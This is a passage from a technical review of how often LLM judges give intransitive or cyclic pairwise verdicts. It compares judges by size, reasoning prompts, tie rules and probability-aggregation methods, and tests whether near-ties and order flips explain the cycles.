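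Liu and colleagues looked for cycles using prompted LLM judges, which compared all six pairs in each set of four answers. The share of sets containing a cycle ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 62.5% for a judge that flipped a coin for every pair. When a set contains a cycle, normally one or two of its four triads are cyclic, so these figures correspond to roughly 1.3% to 4.1% of triads, close to the range for news summaries. The same test could measure a strict cycle rate for PairRM or a generative reward model, but would require three extra comparisons per set.

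Liu and colleagues also tested whether removing contradictions helps when a judge's verdicts are the rewards for training a chatbot. They discarded the verdicts that conflicted with an estimated overall ranking of the answers. The resulting chatbot scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 51.6 for a chatbot trained on plain win rates. The 1.3-point gain is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between repeated training runs, which is about 1 point.

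## Do larger and stronger judges produce fewer cycles?

Within a model family, larger judges usually violate transitivity less often than smaller ones. Much of the improvement comes from fewer order flips, and there is less evidence that stronger judges also produce fewer strict cycles. Nobody appears to have published violation rates for the strongest current models.

### Four judges on the same answers

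The main evidence on size comes from *TrustJudge*, published by Wang and colleagues at ICLR 2026. They used 80 general questions from MT-Bench and 500 harder ones from ArenaHard. The answers came from models ranging in ability from Alpaca-13B, an early open chatbot, to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts disagreed.

The table shows the share of answer sets with at least one violation and how often the judge agreed with human-checked reference verdicts.

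| Judge | Sets of four answers | Sets of five answers | Agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 54.7% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 37.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 15.2% | 80.4% |

These rates include violations caused by ties, and one intransitive triple counts against the whole set, so they are not cycle rates. The chance levels are 94% for sets of four and 99.7% for sets of five. Brocai and Becker cite *TrustJudge* as finding that ties caused 85% to 90% of the violations. If that share held for every judge, strict cycles would make up at most about 5% of triples for Llama-3.2-3B and 1% for Llama-3.1-70B.

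Among the three Llama judges, violations on sets of four fell by more than three quarters from the 3-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion-parameter model. The pattern is less consistent across companies. GPT-4o had more violations than Llama-3.1-70B, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 14.0%, had fewer than Llama-3.1-8B.

The four judges rank in the same order on agreement with the reference verdicts. This is weaker support than it looks, because a tie counts as wrong whenever the reference verdict has a winner, so a judge that flips often does badly on both measures.

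### Exceptions to the trend

Wang and colleagues also tested judges from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They report that the Gemma model with 9 billion parameters was more consistent than the one with 27 billion.

Models of nearly the same size can also differ widely. A separate test used 120 questions with ten answers each. The violation ratio for sets of four answers, averaged over eight task types, was 12.5% for Gemma-2-9B, 18.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma had the lowest ratio on seven of the eight types. The gap between Gemma and Qwen is about as large as the gap between the 3B and 8B Llama judges in the main test.

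In a third test, the judges compared answers to 120 ArenaHard questions on factuality, coherence or helpfulness, one criterion at a time. Llama-3.1-70B violated transitivity in 44.7% of sets of four, compared with 42.6% for Qwen2.5-32B and 48.8% for Gemma-2-27B. The 70B model's rate was six times as high as in the main test, a bigger change than the difference between any two sizes of Llama. The questions, answers and prompts all differed between the two tests, so it is unclear what caused the increase.

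### A reasoning model that did worse

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek made it by training Llama-3.1-8B on text from the much larger R1 model. As a judge, it violated transitivity in 44.6% of sets of four and 64.0% of sets of five, compared with 20.3% and 37.0% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B.

The distilled model may never have learned to judge as well as the model it is compared with. DeepSeek started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained it to imitate R1's output, whereas the other judge is the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that reinforcement training on mathematics made the distilled model forget how to judge, but this doesn't fit well because the model had no reinforcement training of its own.

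It may also have flipped more often, which would have created more ties. A method Wang and colleagues propose for reducing violations partly tests this. The method adds the judge's probabilities for each outcome (win, loss or tie) across the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest total, so a flip no longer automatically becomes a tie.

| Judge | Violations in sets of four, flips recorded as ties | Violations in sets of four, probabilities added |
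|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.6% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% |

Changing how flips are treated shrinks the gap between the reasoning model and Llama-3.1-8B from 24 percentage points to under 8, but the reasoning model still has three times as many violations as Llama.

Flips could also cause some of the remaining violations. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on which of two passages was more relevant to a search, and found that 24% to 45% of pairs became ties because the verdict flipped. On about three quarters of those pairs, the model was more than 95% confident both times. Adding the probabilities from two such confident but opposite verdicts leaves only a small difference to decide the winner. A judge with many such pairs would pick many winners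 almost arbitrarily, and those picks can violate transitivity.

The test settings may also have disadvantaged the reasoning model. Wang and colleagues limited each output to 2,048 tokens, and a reasoning model can use that many before it reaches a verdict. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 1. Long chains of reasoning give two runs more room to diverge, so some flips may not have been caused by the order of the answers. Figures on how often each judge flipped and how often it reached the token limit would help separate these explanations.

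There is some evidence of a real weakness. Pokharel and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's output, and it produced more strict cycles than Llama-3-8B on all four sets of records. Recording flips as ties can't explain that result, although position bias might.

The weakness doesn't seem to extend to the full-size DeepSeek-R1. In the study by Feng and colleagues, its verdicts on similar answers needed 6.4 changes per question to fit a single ranking, compared with 7.4 for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning.

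### Size in other studies

Most comparisons within a model family favour the larger judge.

| Study | Measure | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Violations when judging overall quality | Llama-3-8B: 10.8% | Llama-3-70B: 7.6% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Strict cycles per search query | Llama-3-8B: 28.7 | Llama-3-70B: 10.0 |
| Brocai and Becker | Violations on school texts, ties included | Gemma-3-4B: 27.2% | Gemma-3-12B: 7.8% |
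| Brocai and Becker | Same | Ministral-3-3B: 6.6% | Ministral-3-14B: 4.9% |
| Brocai and Becker | Same | GPT-5.4 nano: 10.7% | GPT-5.4 mini: 9.9% |
| Feng and colleagues | Changes needed per question, similar answers | Qwen3-4B: 6.1 | Qwen3-30B: 6.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | Same | Qwen3-30B: 6.4 | Qwen3-235B: 5.2 |

The one reversal may have occurred because Qwen3-30B isn't clearly the larger judge. It uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3-4B uses all 4 billion.

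The pattern is much less consistent across model families. On long answers, Jahan and colleagues found more violations for Llama-4-Scout and Gemini-2.5-Flash than for the older GPT-4o. Among the judges that Gupta and Kumar tested on news summaries, Mistral-Small had the most cycles and, at 24 billion parameters, was the smallest whose size is known. But Qwen-2.5-72B had more cycles than Llama-3.1-70B, which is about the same size. Pokharel and colleagues, who used small models for triage, also found more cycles for Qwen than for Llama. In Xu and colleagues' study, whether GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo had fewer violations depended on the tie band.

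A strong general model can be less consistent than a very small one. On similar answers, Feng and colleagues measured 6.7 changes per question for GPT-5-Chat and 6.1 for Qwen3-4B. Their abstract reports inconsistent preferences in "nearly a quarter" of difficult cases for both Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, but the detailed results give 25% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-5-Chat.

### Fewer cycles or fewer order flips?

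A stronger judge could have fewer violations because its preferences fit a single ranking better, or because its verdicts depend less on the order of the answers. Feng and colleagues' results mostly support the second explanation. As with the human judges, each pair with an unstable verdict, out of the 15 pairs per question, needs at least one change.

On similar answers, 25.0% of pairs were unstable for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes. For Llama-3.1-8B, 57.3% were unstable, which accounts for 8.6 of 8.9. Across all 13 judges, unstable pairs account for between 89% and 98% of the changes on these answers.

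The remainder is about 0.3 changes per question for both Gemini-2.5-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B, the best and worst judges on this measure. This doesn't show that they are equally coherent, because Llama has far fewer stable verdicts, and only contradictions between stable verdicts add to the remainder.

Brocai and Becker also found that, across their judges and texts, the violation rate had a correlation of 0.93 with the rate of order flips. Almost all the violations involved ties, so this is weak evidence about strict cycles.

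*TrustJudge* suggests that a judge's strength has some effect beyond changing how many ties it records. When the researchers added the probabilities over both orders, the gap in violation rates between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 13 percentage points to 2, but the smaller model still had twice as many violations. It no longer trailed the larger model in agreement with the reference verdicts (81.7% against 81.6%).

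Order effects can create strict cycles as well as ties. *EigenBench* (2025), which has language models judge one another's answers against a written set of values, tested five fairly small judges that had to pick a winner in every comparison.

| Judge | Pairs with an order flip | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42% | 11% |
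| GPT-4.1 nano | 45% | 15% |

The cycle rate rises with the flip rate partly because the formula takes the comparisons in a circle, which turns position bias into cycles. If GPT-4.1 nano had a perfectly consistent ranking but flipped at its observed rates on randomly chosen pairs, the formula would give a cycle rate of about 28%, nearly twice the actual figure. The same calculation also exceeds the actual rate for the other four judges, so position bias alone could account for all of these cycles.

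Counting only verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped removes this problem but introduces another. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120b flipped least in both prompt layouts, at 24% and 25% of pairs, yet it produced 10 of the 13 cycles. These made up 1.4% of its stable triples, compared with 0.2% for the other three judges combined. A judge that flips less may keep more of its close comparisons, where cycles are more likely. Ten cycles are too few to confirm this explanation, but they show that a lower flip rate need not come with a lower strict cycle rate.

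The clearest sign that model size directly affects how often cycles occur comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The probability of a cycle dropped sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest. The questions were about models' preferences for outcomes in the world, so the result may not carry over to judging the quality of answers.

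### The newest judges

Most of the judges with published rates date from 2023 to 2025. The newest include GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate in both studies that measured it. Its rate was roughly 1.3% to 2.5% of triples in Liu and colleagues' sets of four answers, and 0.5% in the study that used moral wrongs.

GPT-5.2 was also much more decisive on the moral questions. It met the stricter 90% standard from *Do large language models rank moral values?* in 6 of its 12 tournaments, while the other four models together met it in 2 of 48. DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost as few cycles as GPT-5.2 but never met that standard.

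The two GPT-5.4 models had no strict cycles in Brocai and Becker's study, but the sample was small. The published percentages fit totals of about 243 triples for the school texts and 225 for the essays. A judge with a true cycle rate of a little over 1% could still show no cycles in samples of that size. The true rate could be higher still if we exclude the triples in which order flips made a cycle impossible.

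No cycle rates appear to have been published for Claude 4 or later, GPT-6, or Gemini 3 and 4. *EigenBench* includes Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in a larger experiment with 37 models, but gives cycle rates only for the five older judges.

Some methods also exclude these models or change how they work. The moral study needed answer probabilities, so it left out Claude, which doesn't provide them. The researchers also could not extract these probabilities from the other models after reasoning, so GPT-5.2's low rate on moral questions doesn't show how it would judge with reasoning switched on.

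The trend with size is also a poor guide to how current models behave in use, because the answers they judge may be harder to tell apart. When six models of varying ability wrote the answers, Feng and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Pro gave unstable verdicts on 7% of pairs and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B on 22%. When a single capable model wrote all six answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate rose to 25%, higher than Llama's on the easier set. Developers give a strong judge this harder task when they use it to pick the best of several answers from one strong model.

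## Do reasoning, ties and other prompt choices change the rate?

In two studies, judges violated transitivity more often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. The rule for combining a judge's two verdicts on a pair, one for each presentation order, has a much larger effect. Changing only that rule cut one judge's violation rate from 20.3% to 3.8%, mostly by removing ties.

### Reasoning before the verdict

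Xu and colleagues used six prompts to have GPT-4-Turbo compare three closely matched chatbots' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. The direct prompt asks only for a verdict, and the reasoning prompt tells the judge to write out its reasoning first. Some prompts also include a checklist of yes/no questions that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for each instruction. The last two columns show the number of instructions with a violation.

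| Prompt | Pairs with the same winner in both orders | Violations with the tie band | Violations without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60% | 68 | 23 |
| Direct, checklist | 59% | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning | 71% | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning, checklist | 68% | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 61% | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning, checklist, ties allowed | 58% | 193 | 139 |

Reasoning raised the share of instructions with violations from 8.4% to 19.0% with the tie band and from 2.9% to 5.8% without it. Increases of this size are unlikely to be chance. They are surprising because reasoning also made verdicts less likely to change when the answers swapped places, and such changes cause most violations in other studies.

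Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the same pattern on MT-Bench, using six answers to each of 160 prompts. Their judges had to pick a winner, either immediately or after a short explanation. The researchers combined the judgments from the two answer orders in two ways. One rule uses only the verdicts and records a tie if they disagree. The other averages the judge's probabilities and picks the answer with the higher average, so ties almost never occur and the resulting rate is close to a strict cycle rate.

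| Judge | Rule for combining the two orders | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Flips are ties | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | Probabilities averaged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Flips are ties | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probabilities averaged | 4.0% | 2.3% |

The rate is higher with reasoning in all four rows, though for GPT-4o the difference is under half a percentage point. Reasoning also made both judges more accurate on this benchmark. With averaged probabilities, agreement with human preferences rose from 76.5% to 80.0% for Llama and from 85.9% to 87.3% for GPT-4o.

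A likely explanation is that reasoning makes a judge more certain, even on pairs where its verdict depends on the order. A judge that answers directly might give A an 80% chance when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The verdict flips, but the average is 60%, so A still wins. After writing an explanation in favour of one answer, the same judge might give A 99% in the first order and 1% in the second. The average is now 50%, which counts as a tie if there is a tie band. Without the band, a tiny difference from 50% decides the winner almost at random. Reasoning can therefore produce fewer flips but more violations, because when a verdict still flips, the average is a weaker guide to which answer the judge leans toward.

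This account fits the GPT-4o position-bias results from Wang, Zhang and Choi, who measured how far the judge's preference moved, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answers swapped places. Reasoning reduced the average movement from 0.132 to 0.108 but raised the average squared movement, which gives large changes more weight, from 0.056 to 0.100. The two averages would be equal if every change were a complete reversal, so with reasoning most of the movement came from near-complete reversals. For Llama, the squared figure hardly changed (0.172 without reasoning, 0.174 with it), so something else may explain the increase for Llama.

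Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge's own criteria are not transitive when answers are close in quality, and that reasoning brings these criteria out. Cycles caused by such criteria should remain when the answers are swapped, as in the blue-sky example. But with both the direct and the reasoning prompt, all violations except one occurred on instructions where at least one verdict flipped.

These results are about short explanations that older models wrote on request, so they may not apply to models trained to reason at length. Feng and colleagues found that one such model, DeepSeek-R1, was somewhat more consistent than DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

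### Checklists and the option to declare a tie

With the direct prompt, the checklist made almost no difference. Violations fell from 68 to 64 with the tie band, a difference of four in 805 that could easily be chance, and stayed at 23 without it. With reasoning, the checklist seems to have increased violations. The rise from 153 to 177 might still be chance, but when the judge could also declare ties, the count rose from 144 to 193. Xu and colleagues think the criteria that come up in the judge's reasoning may conflict with those on the checklist.

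They also conclude that letting the judge declare ties increases violations, but their numbers are mixed. Without the checklist, the tie option raised the number of violations from 47 to 92 when they did not apply the band, and lowered it from 153 to 144 when they did. The band already converts near-even pairs into ties, so the option adds few more. Ties that the judge declared itself remain when the band is left out, so the 92 probably includes many tie-based violations. The 47 are nearly all strict cycles unless the reasoning judge often produced an average of exactly 50%.

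The tie option also appears to make verdicts less stable, since the share of stable pairs fell from 71% to 61%. Part of this drop may come from the definition Xu and colleagues use, which counts a pair as stable if the judge's preference is on the same side of 50% in both orders. A judge that declared a tie both times would be on neither side, so the pair might count as unstable even though the judge gave the same answer twice. They tested the tie option only together with reasoning, so its effect on a judge that answers directly is unknown.

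### Averaging over both orders

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of handling the order in which a judge sees a pair of responses: averaging its preference over both orders, and showing the pair once in a random order. They tested four groups of three chatbots, which ranged from closely matched to far apart. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaging gave 17% to 44% fewer violations than random order. The reduction was smallest for the closely matched group, from about 82 violations (calculated from the percentage) to 68.

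With GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging the probabilities from both answer orders gave slightly more violations than using a random order. GPT-3.5-Turbo's strong position bias makes the two probabilities largely cancel, so most pairs become ties, which leads to tie-based violations. GPT-4-Turbo's averages are more often clearly above or below 50%, because its verdicts depend more on the answers themselves.

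Although GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate rose slightly, averaging probably replaced most of its strict cycles with tie-based violations. With random order, a judge this biased chooses almost at random in each pair, and most of its violations are strict cycles. After averaging, only about 2% of instructions in the closely matched group still had a violation without the tie band.

Some of the benefit of averaging may come from making more calls to the judge. When Xu and colleagues calculated average win rates for all 20 chatbots, the averaging method used four calls per pair, two in each order, and the random method used one. The soft deviation (SNTD) of the win rates was 0.00040 with the averaging method and 0.00054 with the random method. A fairer comparison would have given the random method four calls per pair, each in a randomly chosen order.

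### Adding probabilities before choosing a winner

Wang and colleagues designed *TrustJudge* partly to stop order flips from turning into ties. The judge first compares A and B, writes a short explanation and ends with one of three verdicts: A, B or a tie. The researchers record the probability of each possible verdict as well as the one the judge gives. They then swap the answers, ask again, and relabel the second set of probabilities so that both sets refer to the same answers. Finally, they add the two sets together, and the outcome with the largest total is the result. If p₁ holds the probabilities from the first order and p₂ those from the second, the total for outcome k is

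m[k] = p₁[k] + p₂[−k]

where k is 1 if the first answer wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 for a tie. The minus sign does the relabelling. Here is an invented example:

| Order | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| B shown first | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| Total | 105% | 15% | 80% |

The judge picks A in the first order and B in the second, so the usual rule records a tie. *TrustJudge* makes A the winner because the judge was more confident when it picked A.

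Llama-3.1-8B's violation rate fell from 20.3% to 3.8% for sets of four answers and from 37.0% to 8.5% for sets of five. Wang and colleagues also ran a separate test in which the judges assessed one quality at a time. In that test, the violation rate for triples fell from 18.3% to 5.5% for Llama-3.1-70B, from 17.4% to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 19.6% to 8.2% for Gemma-2-27B.

To see how much of this comes from removing ties, suppose the researchers had settled every tie by tossing a coin. By the same reasoning as for the search results, at least a quarter of the sets with a violation would then contain a cycle, so the coin tosses could eliminate violations from at most three quarters of those sets.

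*TrustJudge* removed 81% of the violations for Llama-3.1-8B, a little more than coin tosses could have. For Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and the distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, it removed between 73% and 76%, about the most coin tosses could have. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it removed only 55%. Most of the fall could therefore come from having fewer ties. The number of ties each method produced and the number of strict cycles left would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues don't report them.

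Results from a second method in the same paper also suggest that removing ties matters most. This method keeps only the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, meaning the text is more predictable to the model, so a verdict that flips when the order is swapped can't create a tie. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate for sets of four to 6.6%, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo it worked better than adding probabilities (4.8% against 6.3%).

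Adding probabilities still picks the better answer more often than settling ties by coin toss. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested nearly the same rule and gave half a point for a tie, which is the expected score from a coin toss. With reasoning and a tie option, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MT-Bench was 57.5% when they combined the finished verdicts and 78.1% when they combined the probabilities first. For GPT-4o, accuracy rose only from 86.1% to 86.5%.

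Their transitivity results differ between judges in a similar way. If coin tosses had settled the ties, Llama-3.1-8B would have had cycles in at least 5.5% of triples without reasoning and 5.9% with it. Averaging the probabilities instead gave 2.3% and 4.0%. For GPT-4o with reasoning, the minimum for coin tosses is about 0.7%, the same as the actual rate. This is consistent with reasoning removing much of the information the probabilities would otherwise carry.

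### Scoring answers one at a time

A judge that scores each answer separately assigns a probability to every possible score. Comparing answers by their average or most likely score cannot produce a cycle as long as each answer's probabilities stay the same. But Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested two methods that compare the full distributions, and these can produce cycles.

The first asks which answer would more often get the higher score if the judge drew one score at random for each. Suppose that the judge scores answers from 1 to 9 and considers three scores equally likely for each answer:

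| Answer | Equally likely scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A scores higher than B, B scores higher than C, and C scores higher than A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. Mathematicians call this the paradox of nontransitive dice.

The second method compares the distributions position by position, lowest score against lowest and so on, and picks the answer that is ahead in more positions. It gives the same cycle here because A is ahead of B on the lowest and highest scores, B is ahead of C on the middle and highest, and C is ahead of A on the lowest and middle.

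Such cycles hardly ever occurred on MT-Bench. The position-by-position method had a rate of 0.0% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with or without reasoning. The random-draw method had a rate of 0.6% for GPT-4o with reasoning and 0.2% without, and at most 0.1% for Llama. Real score distributions are usually much narrower than those in the table. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points with reasoning and 0.9 without, compared with about 3 for answers A and B.

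Comparing a judge's average scores rules out cycles but can reduce accuracy. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on up to 87.3% of MT-Bench pairs when it named the better answer, and on up to 84.8% when its average scores were compared. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement rose from 80.0% to 81.5%. Comparing the most likely scores also rules out cycles but produces many ties. When the judges scored without reasoning, GPT-4o tied 21% of pairs and Llama tied 45%.

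### Rewording the questions and discarding inconsistent verdicts

Another approach is to collect extra verdicts and discard the least consistent. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench. Twenty chatbots answered all five versions. A judge, either GPT-5 or the open evaluator M-Prometheus-14B, then compared every pair of answers to each version. Each of the eight question categories has ten questions, so the five versions gave 50 complete sets of verdicts per category.

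The researchers counted the cycles of three and four answers in each set, including cycles with some ties but not those made entirely of ties. They kept the 25 sets with the lowest counts in each category and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to repeated samples of 20 of those sets.

Rewording usually produced more cycles and ties than having the chatbots answer the original wording several times. Huang and colleagues suggest that rewording reveals how close some contests are. The lower cycle count in the final data therefore comes from discarding half of the data.

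The researchers chose the remaining sets for having few cycles, so the rate among them understates how often the judge produces cycles. Even if a judge tossed a coin for every pair, keeping the half of the sets with the fewest cyclic triads would lower its expected cycle rate from 25% to about 24%, with 20 answers per set. A real judge's rate could fall much further, because some questions produce many more cycles than others.

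Huang and colleagues found that discarding the inconsistent sets brought the rankings closer to the public Arena leaderboard, which is based on human votes. Averaged over the eight categories, the rank correlation rose from 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 as the judge and from 0.83 to 0.86 with Prometheus. For both judges, however, discarding these sets made the rankings worse in the humanities and STEM categories.

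Part of the gain seems to come from dropping whole questions. The filter ranks all 50 sets in a category together, so it can discard all five versions of a question that produces many cycles. When the researchers instead kept the two most consistent versions of every question, the correlation for GPT-5 was 0.86, the same as with no filtering. For Prometheus it was 0.85, about halfway between the filtered and unfiltered results.

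Huang and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which a true ranking exists and every verdict has the same chance of being wrong. They prove that a majority vote needs about half as many sets to recover the ranking if none of the sets contains a cycle, although finding such sets may mean discarding many others. The proof does not cover a judge whose settled preferences are cyclic. For that judge, discarding sets with cycles would favour questions on which the cycle does not appear, and the final ranking would not show it.

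## Do near-ties account for most cycles?

Near-tie pairs probably account for most cycles, but no study appears to have measured their share. The best evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who had GPT-4-Turbo compare three closely matched chatbots. Without the tie band, the judge violated transitivity on 23 of 805 instructions. On 22 of those 23, it changed at least one verdict when the answers swapped places. This evidence is indirect, because a judge with conflicting criteria would also produce most of its cycles among answers of similar quality.

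### What noise alone predicts

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and decides each pair independently. Write a, b and c for the strengths of three answers, where a is e raised to the power of A's hidden score, and so on. A then beats B with probability a/(a + b). For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the probability is

a/(a + b) × b/(b + c) × c/(a + c)

For the cycle in the other direction, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, it is

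b/(a + b) × c/(b + c) × a/(a + c)

Both expressions have abc on top and the same product underneath, so the two directions are equally likely. The chance of a cycle in either direction is

P(cycle) = 2abc / [(a + b)(b + c)(a + c)]

The table gives this chance when A is as far ahead of B as B is of C.

| A beats B, and B beats C | A beats C | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
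| 70% | 84% | 15% |
| 80% | 94% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 0.5% |

Noise produces many cycles only when all three answers are closely matched, not just two. If A and B are exactly even and each beats C 95% of the time, a cycle appears in 4.75% of cases. If each beats C 99% of the time, this falls to about 1%.

A low overall cycle rate can therefore come from noise that affects only a few triples. The rates for news summaries average 2.3%. A judge would reach that figure if 9% of its triples were exactly even and it made no mistakes on the rest.

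Noise of this kind is equally likely to produce a cycle in either direction round the three chatbots. If it caused the 23 violations in the closely matched group, nearly all of which are strict cycles, about half should run each way. A split as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur only about 1% of the time. The directions would therefore help test this explanation, but Xu and colleagues don't report them.

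An uneven split between the two cycle directions would count against Bradley–Terry noise, but other kinds of noise can also favour one direction. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, and a judge picks at random on one call in ten but is otherwise correct. The better answer then wins each comparison 95% of the time, however far apart the two answers are. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires one mistake and has a 4.5% chance, while the opposite cycle requires two mistakes and has a 0.24% chance.

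Chawla and colleagues included such lapses in their model of LLM preferences because LLMs often refuse to choose between two options and may say they are picking at random. A surplus in one direction would therefore need a second check, such as showing the judge the three answers again to see whether the same cycle returns.

### Three chatbots of similar strength

Xu and colleagues took the published answers of 20 chatbots to the AlpacaEval instructions and chose four groups of three chatbots by their win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. In one group, both gaps in win rate between neighbouring chatbots are large. In two groups, one gap is large and the other small, and in the last group both are small. As in their other tests, the researchers averaged the judge's probabilities over both answer orders.

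The percentages below are shares of instructions with a violation. Without the tie band they are close to strict cycle rates.

| Chatbots (leaderboard win rate) | GPT-4-Turbo, with band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
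| Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, violations with the band roughly doubled, from 32 instructions in the most spread-out group to 68 in the closest. Without the band, they rose from 2 to 23, and the groups with one small gap fell in between, at 10 and 8, as expected if noise causes the cycles. Closeness therefore had a proportionally much stronger effect on near-strict cycles than on the headline figure.

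GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate with the band was between 21% and 23% in all four groups. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell the answers apart, since most of the chatbots were better than it at following instructions. For such a judge, almost every pair is a near-tie, however much the answers differ in quality. Without the band, its rate was at most 2%, probably because it chose consistently according to fixed biases.

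The researchers then extended the analysis to every trio among the 20 chatbots. They plotted the violation rate against the gap in win rate between A and B and the gap between B and C. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, both the violation rate and the soft deviation (SNTD) were highest when all three chatbots had similar win rates.

The map's single peak fits the prediction that all three items must be close for violations to occur. If one close pair were enough, the map would show three ridges, because trios with only one close pair lie along three lines through its centre. However, the map's 6,840 points come from only 1,140 trios, each plotted once for each of the six possible orders of its members, and the researchers smoothed the result.

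### Violations and order flips

Xu and colleagues also sorted the instructions by whether the judge's verdicts depended on the order of the answers. They call an instruction consistent if each of the three pairs had the same winner in both orders. For the closest group and the direct prompt, 217 of the 805 instructions were consistent.

| Instructions | Number | Violations with the band | Violations without it |
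|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both orders for all three pairs | 217 | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| At least one order flip | 588 | 67 (11.4%) | 22 (3.7%) |

Only one violation fell on a consistent instruction. If violations were unrelated to order flips, about 18 of the 68 would have done so, and about 6 of the 23 without the band.

The method itself creates part of the link between these violations and the band, because order flips produce many of the ties behind the violations. The result without the band is better evidence about cycles, but it is based on only 23 instructions.

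The researchers also measured the size of the order effect for each trio by adding up how far the judge's preference moved on the three pairs when the answers swapped places. Across all trios, the share of violations rose with this total.

Cycles among consistent instructions are the best candidates for settled intransitive preferences, which the researchers compare to rock-paper-scissors. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning and used a checklist, 5 of 268 consistent instructions had a violation, and all five remained without the band. Chance could still explain them, because a judge that decided at random in each order would give the same answer twice on half of all pairs, and some evenly matched trios would therefore pass as consistent. If 20 of the 268 had passed this way, we would expect about five cycles among them.

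### Why these are only stand-ins for near-ties

A chatbot's win rate is an average over hundreds of instructions, so it doesn't show how similar two chatbots' answers are on any single instruction. If an instruction asks for the capital of France, the strongest and weakest chatbots may give nearly identical answers. On a coding task, two chatbots may have the same win rate even though one writes a working program and the other a broken one.

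The order flips confirm that similar chatbots often write answers the judge can tell apart. In the closest group, GPT-4-Turbo picked the same winner in both orders on about 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Some of this group's cycles may therefore involve pairs that are not close.

Whether two chatbots count as close depends on how AlpacaEval calculates the win rate. Yi-34B and Qwen1.5-72B count as a close pair, with raw win rates of 29.7% and 26.5%. When AlpacaEval corrects for answer length, their rates are 27.2% and 36.6%. That 9.4-point gap is almost as wide as the 11.8-point gap between Qwen1.5-72B and Mistral-7B, which counts as large.

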